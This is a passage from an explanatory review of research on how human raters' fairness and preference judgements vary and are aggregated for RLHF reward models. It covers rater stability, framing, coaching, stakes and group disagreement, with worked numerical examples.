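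Neither question is about whether the whole division is fair. Hosseini and colleagues avoided the word "fair" because people may understand it differently. Several workers commented that an acceptable share "doesn't necessarily mean that it was fair for the whole crew", so a developer who wants a judgement about the whole crew has to ask for one.

People asked whether a share is acceptable may also say yes just because they tend to agree. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, list this acquiescence bias among the habits that can distort labels, along with favouring the first or last option and choosing quick answers to save effort. They found no study that had measured such biases in preference learning. One way to check for acquiescence would be to ask half the raters whether the share is unacceptable and compare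 the two groups' judgements.

### What the shares are worth to other people

Workers were less satisfied when they also saw how much each pirate valued their own bundle and how much that pirate would value the worker's. Across both questions, satisfaction fell from 58% to 47%. The share of answers in which workers called their bundle acceptable fell by 16 percentage points. The fall among those offered a swap was smaller and not statistically significant.

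Hosseini and colleagues suggest that people who think harder about a division notice more reasons why it may be unfair. Workers who saw the extra values did take longer to answer. But they also had a different tutorial, which made them work out what another pirate's bundle was worth to that pirate and may have encouraged them to compare. The statistical tests also treat each worker's ten answers as independent, so they overstate how certain the results are. This hardly matters for a gap as wide as 73% against 31%, but it makes the smaller effect of other people's values less certain.

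Hosseini and colleagues also conclude that people are more satisfied when they can see everyone's bundle, because acceptance was 69% among workers who saw only their own bundle and 81% among those who saw everyone's. But the two groups judged different mixes of divisions, and only the first group judged especially small bundles. For the three kinds of division that both groups judged, Han and colleagues report acceptance rates of 80% and 86%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

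Showing workers the other pirates' values had a less certain effect on selfishness. Workers who saw these values made swaps at another pirate's expense in 72% of the cases where one was possible. The figure was 85% for workers who did not see them, but it counts any swap for a more valuable bundle as selfish, because these workers could not know whether the other pirate would lose. Workers who saw the values made swaps that benefited both pirates in 54% of possible cases, against 70% for workers who could make such swaps only by chance. This difference was not significant either, but there is no sign that workers were looking for mutual gains.

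A developer who wants to learn a welfare function needs to show raters how much each person values their bundle, because raters would otherwise have to guess part of the function's input. Raters can, however, judge their own position by envy-freeness or proportionality without seeing anyone else's values.

### Recipient, spectator or chooser behind a veil

The pirates judged divisions in which they had a place themselves. A 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt shows why this matters. According to Hosseini and colleagues' review, it can explain behaviour in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of money and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. For two people, the model is

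$$U_i = x_i - \alpha \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

Here x<sub>i</sub> is what person i gets and x<sub>j</sub> is what the other person gets. The parameter α measures how much i minds having less than the other, and β how much i minds having more.

A person with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 is choosing between (9, 1) and (4, 4). The equal split is worth 4 to them in either place. In the poorer place, the unequal option is worth 1 − 0.5 × 8 = −3, so they prefer the equal split. In the richer place, it is worth 9 − 0.25 × 8 = 7, so they prefer the unequal option. If they have an even chance of either place, the unequal option is worth 2 on average, so they prefer the equal split. The label changes with the place even though the person's values are the same in all three cases.

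Mixing recipients from both places does not solve this. If half the raters are in the poorer place and half in the richer one, the labels will split evenly and a Bradley-Terry model will give the two options equal scores. The developer might conclude that people judge by a power mean with p = 0.5, although nobody in the example holds that view. An outside spectator is in neither place, and the formula above has no term for a gap between two other people. Estimates of α and β from games therefore cannot replace a spectator's judgement.

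Experiments that Hosseini and colleagues review suggest that people's position affects their fairness judgements in practice. Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe found that the standards people preferred in hypothetical divisions varied from case to case. When people had to bargain until everyone accepted a division, envy mattered less than inequality and efficiency. In a study by Vael Gates, Thomas Griffiths and Anca Dragan, people chose one option for a group to share. They consistently followed the egalitarian rule, picking the option that left the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible.

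A developer can also ask people to choose before they know what position they will hold. Philosophers call this a choice behind a veil of ignorance, after John Rawls, who used it to find fair principles for a society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 2,508 participants in total. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group, and their choice affected their pay. Only some knew their position in the group.

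Weidinger and colleagues report that participants behind the veil of ignorance, who did not know their own position, more often chose the principle of helping the worst-off members. Neither attitudes to risk nor political preferences adequately explained this. These participants were also more likely to keep their choice in a later round, when they knew their position and some could gain by switching. This is good evidence that hiding a rater's position can reduce self-interest in the labels. However, in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, the researchers say that they tested only a harvesting scenario and would like to see results for other uses of AI and other cultures.

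The result on risk matters because the veil turns a question about fairness into a gamble. Someone who does not care about equality might choose (4, 4) to avoid ending up with 1. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi used a similar device to support maximising total utility, arguing that a rational chooser with an equal chance of being anyone would want the highest average, whereas Rawls favoured improving the position of the worst off. So the veil removes a reason to favour oneself but does not establish which welfare function to use. A developer who uses it should measure raters' attitudes to risk separately.

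### Need, taste and belief

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, argue that the judgements of spectators, who have no share to protect, should count as evidence about justice. They consider a theory untenable if it recommends divisions that differ significantly from people's considered moral judgements, but they accept that a good enough theory may eventually be a reason to reject some of those judgements.

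Their problems concern two people who share a fixed bundle and have no earlier claim to it. *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, a related survey, has respondents divide 12 grapefruit between Jones and Smith as justly as possible. The two differ in at most one respect. Smith may need more grapefruit than Jones, have different tastes or believe grapefruit are less nutritious.

The rival rules give different answers when, for example, Jones gets 100 units of a vitamin from each grapefruit and Smith gets only 50.

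- Equal division gives each of them six grapefruit, which provide 600 units for Jones and 300 for Smith. Bargaining that starts from equal shares ends here too, because with only one good neither can offer the other a trade.
- Maximising the smaller amount of vitamin gives Jones four grapefruit and Smith eight, so each gets 400 units.
- Maximising the total gives Jones all 12.

The same numbers could instead measure enjoyment, with Jones liking grapefruit twice as much as Smith does. A rater who gave Smith eight grapefruit to meet a need may see no reason to compensate Smith for enjoying them less. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Yaari and Bar-Hillel found that people's preferences depended both on the size of the numbers and on whether they represented needs, tastes or beliefs.

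This is a problem for methods that learn a welfare function from labels, because such a function must rank the divisions the same way whether the amounts measure vitamins or pleasure. If raters answer the two versions differently, no choice of p or Gini weights will fit both sets of labels. The developer could train a separate model for each kind of benefit, or include the kind of benefit as an input to the model. Besides needs and tastes, Yaari and Bar-Hillel name endowments, effort and contribution, and rights as possible grounds for unequal shares, but do not examine them.

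### Answers that cost something

People answering a hypothetical question can be generous without giving anything up. In *Fairness Preferences, Actual and Hypothetical*, Peng, Naecker and colleagues (2020) designed an experiment to measure how much this affects their choices. One thousand crowdworkers would spend up to an hour transcribing handwriting, then choose between pairs of rules for paying bonuses. Half would vote hypothetically, and the other half would know that one vote, picked at random, would take effect. Within each half, some workers would also see how the rules would distribute the money, including the minimum, maximum and average payment.

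The paper describes the design and planned analysis but reports no results, so the size of the gap it set out to measure is not given. Peng and colleagues planned to train a statistical model to predict real votes from hypothetical ones. If that worked, developers could collect cheap hypothetical labels and correct them. The extra information might make this harder, because a fast worker who sees the distribution can work out which bonus rule pays best. Real votes might then be a worse guide to what workers think is fair, as they were in the investment game.

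Raters have another kind of stake when they know their answers will train a machine. In Treiman, Ho and Kool's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), people played the ultimatum game for small amounts of real money, between $1 and $6, and some learned that their choices would train an AI system. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university. Those who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after learning that their choices no longer trained anything.

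The effect could make labels better or worse, depending on what the developer wants to learn. To predict how people will respond to real offers, the developer needs choices from people who are not thinking about AI training. The extra care may improve labels for a system that should divide things fairly, since these people paid to express a standard they wanted the machine to follow. But the change persisted, so a developer cannot expect the same raters to return to their earlier behaviour when told to forget about the training.

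### What the screen draws attention to

Raters can act only on what they notice, even when the question and the stakes are fixed. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this in *FARPLS*, using videos of a robot arm moving cans into bins. In interviews with 12 people, they found that raters overlooked less obvious details, had trouble deciding what to look for and lost focus over many comparisons. Their labelling system, also called FARPLS, marks unusual features of each movement, picks out key frames such as collisions, and starts with varied pairs so that raters see the range of behaviour early.

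Forty-two people then labelled 105 different pairs, plus ten repeated pairs to check consistency. Half used FARPLS and half used a plain screen showing two videos side by side. The FARPLS group gave the same answer to 89% of repeated pairs, against 79% for the other group. They took longer, averaging 1,877 seconds against 1,350, but did not find the work more mentally demanding. The groups' confidence in their labels did not differ to a statistically significant degree, so confidence would have been a poor guide to consistency.

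The experiment cannot show which feature of the system helped. FARPLS also monitors raters' consistency, encourages those who are consistent and suggests a break to those who are not. This feedback may have made people more attentive or taught them to stick to whatever rule they began with.

If the screen for a fairness question highlights the smallest share, raters will probably attend more to the worst-off person, and if it highlights the total, they may attend more to efficiency. Either screen could make labels more consistent by focusing all raters on the same number. A developer could show everyone's share with equal prominence, or randomly vary which number stands out. If the learned welfare function changes with the highlighting, the labels reflect the screen's design as well as the raters' views.

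### Teaching raters to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to answer the way a chosen preference model assumes they do. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a grid, where each move costs fuel, coins earn a little and reaching the destination earns 50 points. Suppose one clip shows the vehicle collecting three coins while driving away from the destination, and another shows it driving three squares towards the destination. The coins cancel the fuel cost, so the first clip scores 0 and the second scores −3.

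The partial return model adds up the rewards within each clip, and ranks the clip with the coins higher. The regret model measures how far the vehicle's decisions fall short of the best possible ones, and ranks the drive towards the destination higher. Most reward-learning methods, including that of Christiano and colleagues, assume partial return. If people judge decisions instead, these methods will misinterpret their labels.

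Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of bringing the labels closer to a chosen model.

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret while people compared clips. The groups had between 39 and 43 people. Both versions moved the labels significantly towards the displayed quantity, although nobody had told the participants to use it.
- They taught people to calculate one of the quantities, with examples and feedback. With ten people per group, both kinds of training had a significant effect. When the researchers trained new groups and then tested them in a different game, the partial-return training still worked but the regret training did not, possibly because the calculation had tired people out.
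- They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people chose the path with better immediate outcomes and others the path that reflected better decision-making. There were nine people per group. The effects were small, and only the wording about immediate outcomes moved labels significantly towards its target.

These groups were small, and the researchers excluded many people who misunderstood the game or were inattentive, including 33 of the 60 participants in the experiment on wording. The results therefore describe people who understood the task well, and typical raters may not understand it as well.

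Labels that fitted the assumed model more closely usually produced a better reward function, but not always. After the partial-return training, people's labels fitted that model much better, yet the reward functions learned from them performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the partial-return model. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step does not change a comparison between clips of equal length, but it can change whether a vehicle should finish its journey or keep driving. Such comparisons therefore lack the information needed to settle which the vehicle should do, even when the labels fit the model well.

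Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer the objection that coached raters merely repeat the researcher's theory by saying that they try to change only how people turn their values into comparisons, not the values themselves. They add that a simpler model that makes learning easier or comes with mathematical guarantees might be more useful than even a perfect description of human judgement.

The reply is convincing for the researchers' game, because they set the value of coins, fuel and the destination and taught these values to every group. They could then check whether the learned reward function led to good driving by those values. Developers have no such standard for checking fairness labels, because they are trying to learn how raters weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Training raters in how to compare divisions can therefore replace the raters' values with the trainer's.

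Suppose one developer teaches raters the Gini weights that FPbRL uses, 1 and ½, while another teaches weights of 1 and 0.8. If the raters apply the weights they were taught, the first group will choose (4, 4) over (9, 1), and the second will choose (9, 1), by 8.2 to 7.2. Both groups will be highly consistent and both reward models will predict their labels well, but each developer will only have recovered the weights it taught.

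A developer can more safely teach raters to read the chart, check that they can identify the worst-off person and explain whether the amounts are money or wellbeing, because none of this has to suggest how much weight to give equality. Instructions about what to ignore are harder to classify. For example, telling raters to judge each clip on its own would make their labels fit FPbRL but stop them from taking earlier injustices into account.

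Labels from an uncoached group would help to show whether coaching has improved raters' understanding or changed their standard. In the vehicle game, uncoached people judged more by regret than by partial return. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested coaching in a different game, the uncoached group's labels fitted regret better than the coached group's labels fitted partial return. For fairness, a developer could likewise find the welfare function that best fits uncoached raters before deciding what to teach. If coached raters then make fewer mistakes than uncoached raters on factual questions, such as who receives least, but answer similarly when equality conflicts with total benefit, the coaching has probably improved their understanding without changing their standard.

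## Whether a rater gives the same answer twice

Suppose 100 raters each choose once between (9, 1) and (4, 4), and 70 of them pick the equal split. Those 70 might pick it every time and the other 30 never. Or all 100 might be unsure, each picking it 70% of the time. A developer would get the same labels and train the same reward model in both cases, and could distinguish them only by asking the same people again. Raters with firm views would all repeat their answers, while unsure raters would do so only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

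### The same kidney patients, ten times

Freedman and colleagues used workers' choices between patients to break ties in a kidney exchange, but each worker saw each pair of patients only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated such questions over two weeks. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and invited them to up to ten sessions of 60 choices each. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, each shown once in the smaller study and twice in the larger one. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of their details to make the pairs harder to recognise. Many participants dropped out, and the results cover the 19 people in the smaller study and 52 in the larger one who answered at least 300 questions.

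The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to have an obvious answer and three to divide people. They measured response stability as the share of a person's answers that matched their more common choice. In the larger study, stability was 99% or higher on the obvious pairs and 86% to 88% on the divisive ones. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer. The paper's abstract says that people changed 10% to 18% of their answers on controversial pairs, but the figure in its tables is 10% to 14%.

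Even a rater who picks the same patient 86% of the time would give two different answers 24% of the time if asked twice. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on this measure, not 50%, because one side nearly always comes up more often by chance.

People changed their answers more often when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, and people were more stable when their model gave the two patients very different scores. The amount of information does not explain the changes, since people were 99% stable on an obvious pair in which all five details differed. Carelessness does not seem to explain them either. On the divisive pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 or 10 for the others.

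Close calls reveal the most about a rater's welfare function, but they are also the questions a rater is most likely to answer inconsistently. For example, a rater whose p is near 0.5 finds (9, 1) and (4, 4) about equally good, so choosing between them narrows down p the most, but the rater may choose differently the next time. Hiranandani and colleagues use binary searches to elicit how heavily raters weigh errors, and these searches lead raters towards such close calls.

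Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's 60 answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement comes from training on so few answers, since models from different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule. The nine-point difference suggests that people did decide somewhat differently from one session to the next. Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, not far below the 80% for the same person, but the two figures are not quite comparable because the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise.

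### A change of mind or noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight details per patient and report on 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often on pairs with more trade-offs. Models had error rates 5% to 16% higher for the people with the least stable answers than for those with stable answers, and the errors for the least stable group grew from session to session.

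A stability score does not show why an answer changed. A rater who answers A, A, A, B, B, B over six sessions has the same score as one who answers A, B, A, B, A, B. The rater who switched once may have reconsidered, and if so the developer should probably train the model on the later answers. The rater who kept alternating is more likely to be undecided or inattentive, so the latest answer deserves no special weight. In the survey, some people relied on fewer of the patients' details as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had settled on a principle or were bored.

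Interviews can get closer to people's reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 US adults to explain their choices aloud. Each person compared three pairs of kidney patients, two of them from the divisive pairs that Boerstler and colleagues had used. People considered who would gain the most years of life, who needed a kidney most urgently, how many others depended on the patient, who would look after the new kidney and who had behaved irresponsibly. Some also thought it unfair to count things a patient could not control, such as obesity with a genetic cause.

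Two people could use the same detail for different reasons. Some gave priority to patients who had waited longer because those patients had suffered longer on dialysis, and others because it was those patients' turn. A few considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, since the interviewer had told them that patients live five to ten years on dialysis on average.

Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life. Two changed their view of dependants after the interviewer asked for their reasons. Six people were unsure of their choices, and some said more information might change them. An ordinary survey would have recorded a label from each of these people but not their doubts. The study is too small to show how common such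 changes are, and the interviewer's questions may have prompted some of them.

The interviews also show that some participants' judgements don't fit a fixed-weight model. Such a model multiplies each difference between two patients by a constant and adds up the results, so going from one dependant to two counts as much as going from none to one. Several participants cared only whether a patient had any dependants. Others counted children only if they were young, or ignored a difference in waiting time if it was small. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules of this kind. A fixed-weight model will make mistakes about such people even if their answers never change, and a developer could wrongly conclude from those mistakes that their answers are unstable.

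### Labels that are not preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels do not record a preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers, which he called non-attitudes. Psychologists later showed that people also build preferences on the spot, which is why framing can change them. The table lists the four types of answer that Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish, with an invented fairness example of each.

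| Type | What lies behind the answer | Fairness example | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task requires an answer | Picks at random between two traffic-light schedules | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement built from whatever stands out | Picks the equal split only when the screen highlights the smallest share | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
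| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | Reads the chart the wrong way round | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Picks the equal split on any day and in any wording | Use for training |

The usual training loss cannot distinguish a rater who has no opinion from one who thinks two options are equally fair. Over many answers, random picks add the same average loss as sincere "equally fair" labels. Both push the two options' scores together, so a system can learn that the options are equally fair from people who have no view on the matter.

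Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks: ask the same question at another time, reword it, swap the order of the options, and compare answers to related questions. Low agreement over time suggests a non-attitude, meaning the rater has no real opinion on the question. Sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference, meaning one formed while answering. A rater who always takes "fair" to mean "equal" would pass every check, even if the developer meant something broader. Detecting that mismatch requires interviews or a comparison of how different groups use the word.

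### What the consistency figures measure

Ghafouri and colleagues tested their argument on two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of these pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

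These rates are a poor guide to how often people contradict themselves, because they are based on answers to similar prompts rather than to the same question asked twice. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 136 inconsistent pairs from PRISM and found that only 65 involved the same reply. In the rest, people had given different scores to different replies, as the task required. In PluriHarms, the software found just seven pairs of similar prompts. One researcher judged three of these pairs equivalent and decided which prompt was worse in each of the other four. In more than 100 of the 240 inconsistent PluriHarms cases, the rater had scored the worse prompt clearly higher, as the researcher expected.

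Stricter tests, which compare ratings of identical or equivalent items, give better evidence. In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs were exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they started from inconsistent cases, these counts don't show what share of all labels are non-attitudes. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a rater could see as balanced or as evasive. On the three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to an equivalent request.

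Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. According to the paper's appendix, drawing only from the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure matches only the sum of these two results. Similarly, the reported 13-point shift in the average harm rating is the gap between the two halves, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only six or seven points.

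It is also doubtful that the filter picks out inconsistent people. For each rater, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance expected from a random set of that rater's scores. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency. But Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from harmless to dangerous. Someone who gives a high score to everything that mentions self-harm will get a lower ratio than someone who scores a question about prevention differently from a request for instructions. The more careful rater would look less consistent and would also give lower harm ratings on average, which may partly explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

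A filter like this could exclude some people more than others. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings, although personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predict the inconsistency ratio, so there is little sign that filtering would remove a particular demographic group from this dataset. However, the raters it drops are the more permissive ones, so filtering would make the system stricter without anyone having decided to do so.

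Fairness labels may behave differently from harm ratings. A harm score can move from 70 to 90 without changing any choice between two options, and judging a prompt about reactors takes technical knowledge that few raters have. The kidney studies are a closer guide because they repeated identical choices about who should get something scarce. They suggest that fairness labels will be very stable when the answer is obvious and noticeably less stable when it isn't.

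### Auditing the rater's state

Random changes in a rater's answers partly cancel out over many labels, but a change that affects many raters in the same direction does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for such shifts. They are mainly concerned with prolonged stress, especially from distressing material, rather than ordinary tiredness. Suppose stressed raters produce a fifth of the labels, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a soothing reply. The average preference then shifts 3 percentage points toward soothing replies, however many labels the developer collects.

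Shared working conditions also make raters less independent of each other. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as illustrations because nobody has measured the correlation among such raters.

Developers rarely record how raters feel, so the auditor relies on indirect signs. Timestamps show how long a session has lasted and when the rater took breaks, and recent prompts show how much distressing material the rater has seen. After allowing for changes in topic and instructions, the auditor looks for preferences that drift during a session or shift for many raters at once.

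Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk had not tried the audit on any data by the end of September 2026. Their planned pilot would compare the emotional style of three versions of one language model, but they acknowledge that it could not show whether the raters' state had caused any difference. A fairness project could start with a simpler check by putting the questions in random order and comparing answers from early and late in a session. Both sets should show the same inequality aversion on average, and a difference would suggest that tired raters fall back on a simpler rule.

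### Repeats, undecided answers, time and weights

Repeating some questions is the cheapest safeguard when each rater answers thousands. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of a rater's questions, with at least 20 other questions between the original and its repeat, and preferably on another day. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a budget of $5,000. But they also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which would add 30% or more to a fairness survey of 50 questions. Even with 20 repeats, a rater who gives the same answer 86% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from about 70% to 100%. Twenty repeats are usually enough to identify someone who is guessing, but not to rank careful raters.

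Repeating questions on another day is harder because many people don't come back. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in Keswani and colleagues' survey, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. Those who stayed may have been more conscientious than those who left, so the survey may understate how often typical raters change their answers.

An "undecided" option is easy to add, but a developer should keep it separate from "equally fair". An "equally fair" answer tells the developer something about the welfare function, and one such label replaces many forced choices that would only average out to a tie. The developer can leave out "undecided" answers, which don't provide this information. However, raters may choose "undecided" to save effort, and the developer would then lose answers to the close comparisons that would have been most informative. Ghafouri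 and colleagues suggest tracking how often raters use the option, since frequent use may point to an unclear question.

More time helps only if people use it to think. The median choice in the larger of Boerstler and colleagues' studies took about six seconds, yet slower answers were not more stable, probably because hard questions both take longer and leave people unsure. An interviewer who asks for reasons can bring out considerations that a rater had overlooked, but interviews cost much more. Keswani and colleagues paid at least $20 per interview, or nearly $7 for each of its three choices, though they also learned the raters' reasons. A cheaper version would have raters answer, write a sentence of explanation and answer again. Keeping both answers would show the developer how often reflection changes them.

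Weighting by stability keeps every rater but listens more to the steady ones. The training loss becomes

$$L = \sum_a s_a L_a$$

where L<sub>a</sub> is the cross-entropy loss on rater a's labels and s<sub>a</sub> is that rater's stability. The developer still has to pay for the repeats that supply s<sub>a</sub>, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether such weighting improves reward models.

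Weighting raters by stability can also distort the result. Under Pardeshi and colleagues' formula for errors on close calls, a careful rater with p = 0 nearly always picks (4, 4) over (9, 1), and one with p = 1 usually picks (9, 1). An equally careful rater with p = 0.5 is indifferent, so their answers look like guesses. On this question, the weighting would favour the two more extreme views over the moderate one.

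To avoid this, the developer can base the weights on easy questions, such as (4, 4) against (3, 1), where one option is better for both people. A rater who changes their answer to such a question is probably not paying attention, but one who switches between (4, 4) and (9, 1) may find them equally fair.

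## Disagreement between raters and how it is combined

Raters who never change their answers can still disagree with each other. Suppose 60 out of 100 raters always choose (4, 4) over (9, 1), and the other 40 always choose (9, 1). A Bradley-Terry model trained on everyone's pooled labels learns a score gap of 0.41 in favour of the equal split. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters were hesitant and each chose the equal split 60% of the time. Choosing the equal split overrules 40 people in the first case, but matches everyone's usual answer in the second.

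### What a pooled score leaves out

Training the policy can hide the disagreement further. If the reference model picks each split half the time, the trained policy picks the equal split 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.2 and 98% at β = 0.1, where β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong optimisation can turn a small gap in scores into a large change in behaviour.

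Asking raters the same question repeatedly can separate firm views from hesitant ones, but it isn't enough to recover the whole range of views in a population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise labels alone cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more options.

Pooling also loses information about how much people care. Suppose 60 raters value option A at 0.5 and option B at 0, while 40 raters value B at 1 and A at 0. The average value is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. Let τ measure how reliably raters pick the option they value more. At τ = 5, the first group picks A 92% of the time and the second picks B 99% of the time. A therefore wins 56% of all comparisons and gets the higher score, although B is worth more on average.

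Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss by comparing the best achievable average utility with what a method achieves in its worst case. They call the ratio distortion. If each rater supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\tau}}{1-e^{-\tau}}$$

which is about 2.5 at τ = 5. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win comparisons against any rival policy, comes very close to this limit. The worst case for an ordinary reward model is about twice as bad or worse when τ is large. If the policy must also stay near a reference model, its distortion can grow exponentially with τ, or without any limit, depending on how the developer samples the pairs.

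Average utility is a natural target when raters are users judging what serves them. It is a less obvious target for fairness judgements, because it gives more weight to raters with stronger feelings, and feeling strongly about how something is divided between two strangers does not entitle a rater to a larger say in it.

### Who disagreed about the comments

In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) studied which people disagree about fair treatment. They took Dorner and colleagues' pairs of online comments that mention different groups, removed pairs whose comments differed in meaning, and kept the 1,500 on which earlier raters had disagreed most. For the typical pair, two answers drawn at random differed 56% of the time, compared with 20% in the earlier data. The results therefore apply to hard cases and do not show how often people disagree about ordinary ones.

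One thousand crowdworkers each judged 20 pairs of comments, and at least ten workers judged each pair. They said whether they thought a moderator could fairly delete one comment and keep the other, then guessed how the average American would answer. The table shows each group's odds of accepting different treatment, relative to a comparison group. A figure below 1 means the group called different treatment unfair more often than the comparison group did. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

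| Group | Compared with | Own opinion | Guess at the average American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 38 or over | Under 38 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 1.10* | 1.13 |
| High school education | Bachelor's degree | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 0.94* | 1.25 |
| White | Non-white | 0.94* | 0.91 |
| Men | Women | 1.01* | 0.97* |

Most of these differences are modest. If 40% of graduates accepted different treatment, an odds ratio of 0.79 would mean that about 35% of people with a high school education did. Independents favoured equal treatment more than supporters of either party. Older workers favoured it more than younger ones but were less likely to expect it of the average American. The paper's text reverses this result for age, but its table supports the version given here.

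Workers' odds of accepting different treatment were 0.68 times as high when the comments differed by gender rather than race, a larger effect than that of the workers' own age or politics. Changing the mix of questions could therefore shift the labels as much as changing the mix of raters.

Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers on labels from each group. They had to use the guesses about the average American, because most of the earlier data they added contained only those. Models trained on different groups' labels gave measurably different results, but a group's own model was not usually the best at predicting that group's answers. For example, the model trained on non-white workers' labels predicted those workers' answers with a balanced accuracy of 56%, while the model trained on white workers' labels reached 58%. Differences in the amount of data may partly explain this.

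They also built an ensemble in which each group's model had one vote. It predicted the labels of eight of nine broad groups significantly better than a single model trained on all the labels. Among 24 narrower groups, such as older white women who were Democrats, it was significantly better for nine and significantly worse for none. For the smallest group, which had five workers, balanced accuracy rose from 45% to 55%.

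The accuracy gaps between groups widened when the groups had equal votes. White workers gained more than non-white workers, which increased the gap between them from 6.5 to 7.9 percentage points, and the gap between older and younger workers grew from 5.5 to 10.4 points. Combining several models often improves accuracy because their separate errors cancel out, so the comparison with one pooled model cannot show how much of the gain came from giving groups equal weight.

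### What group labels do to a language model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how such differences affect a trained language model. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate five qualities of chatbot responses about gender, each on a five-point scale. The qualities included toxicity, emotional awareness and stereotypical bias, but not fairness itself. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs.

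Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, but the results section reports that figure for sensitivity. The percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, not the size of the rating.

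In one study, researchers trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings outscored those trained on Black participants' ratings by a similar amount. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Ratings from people who are easily satisfied may identify fewer faults for a model to correct.

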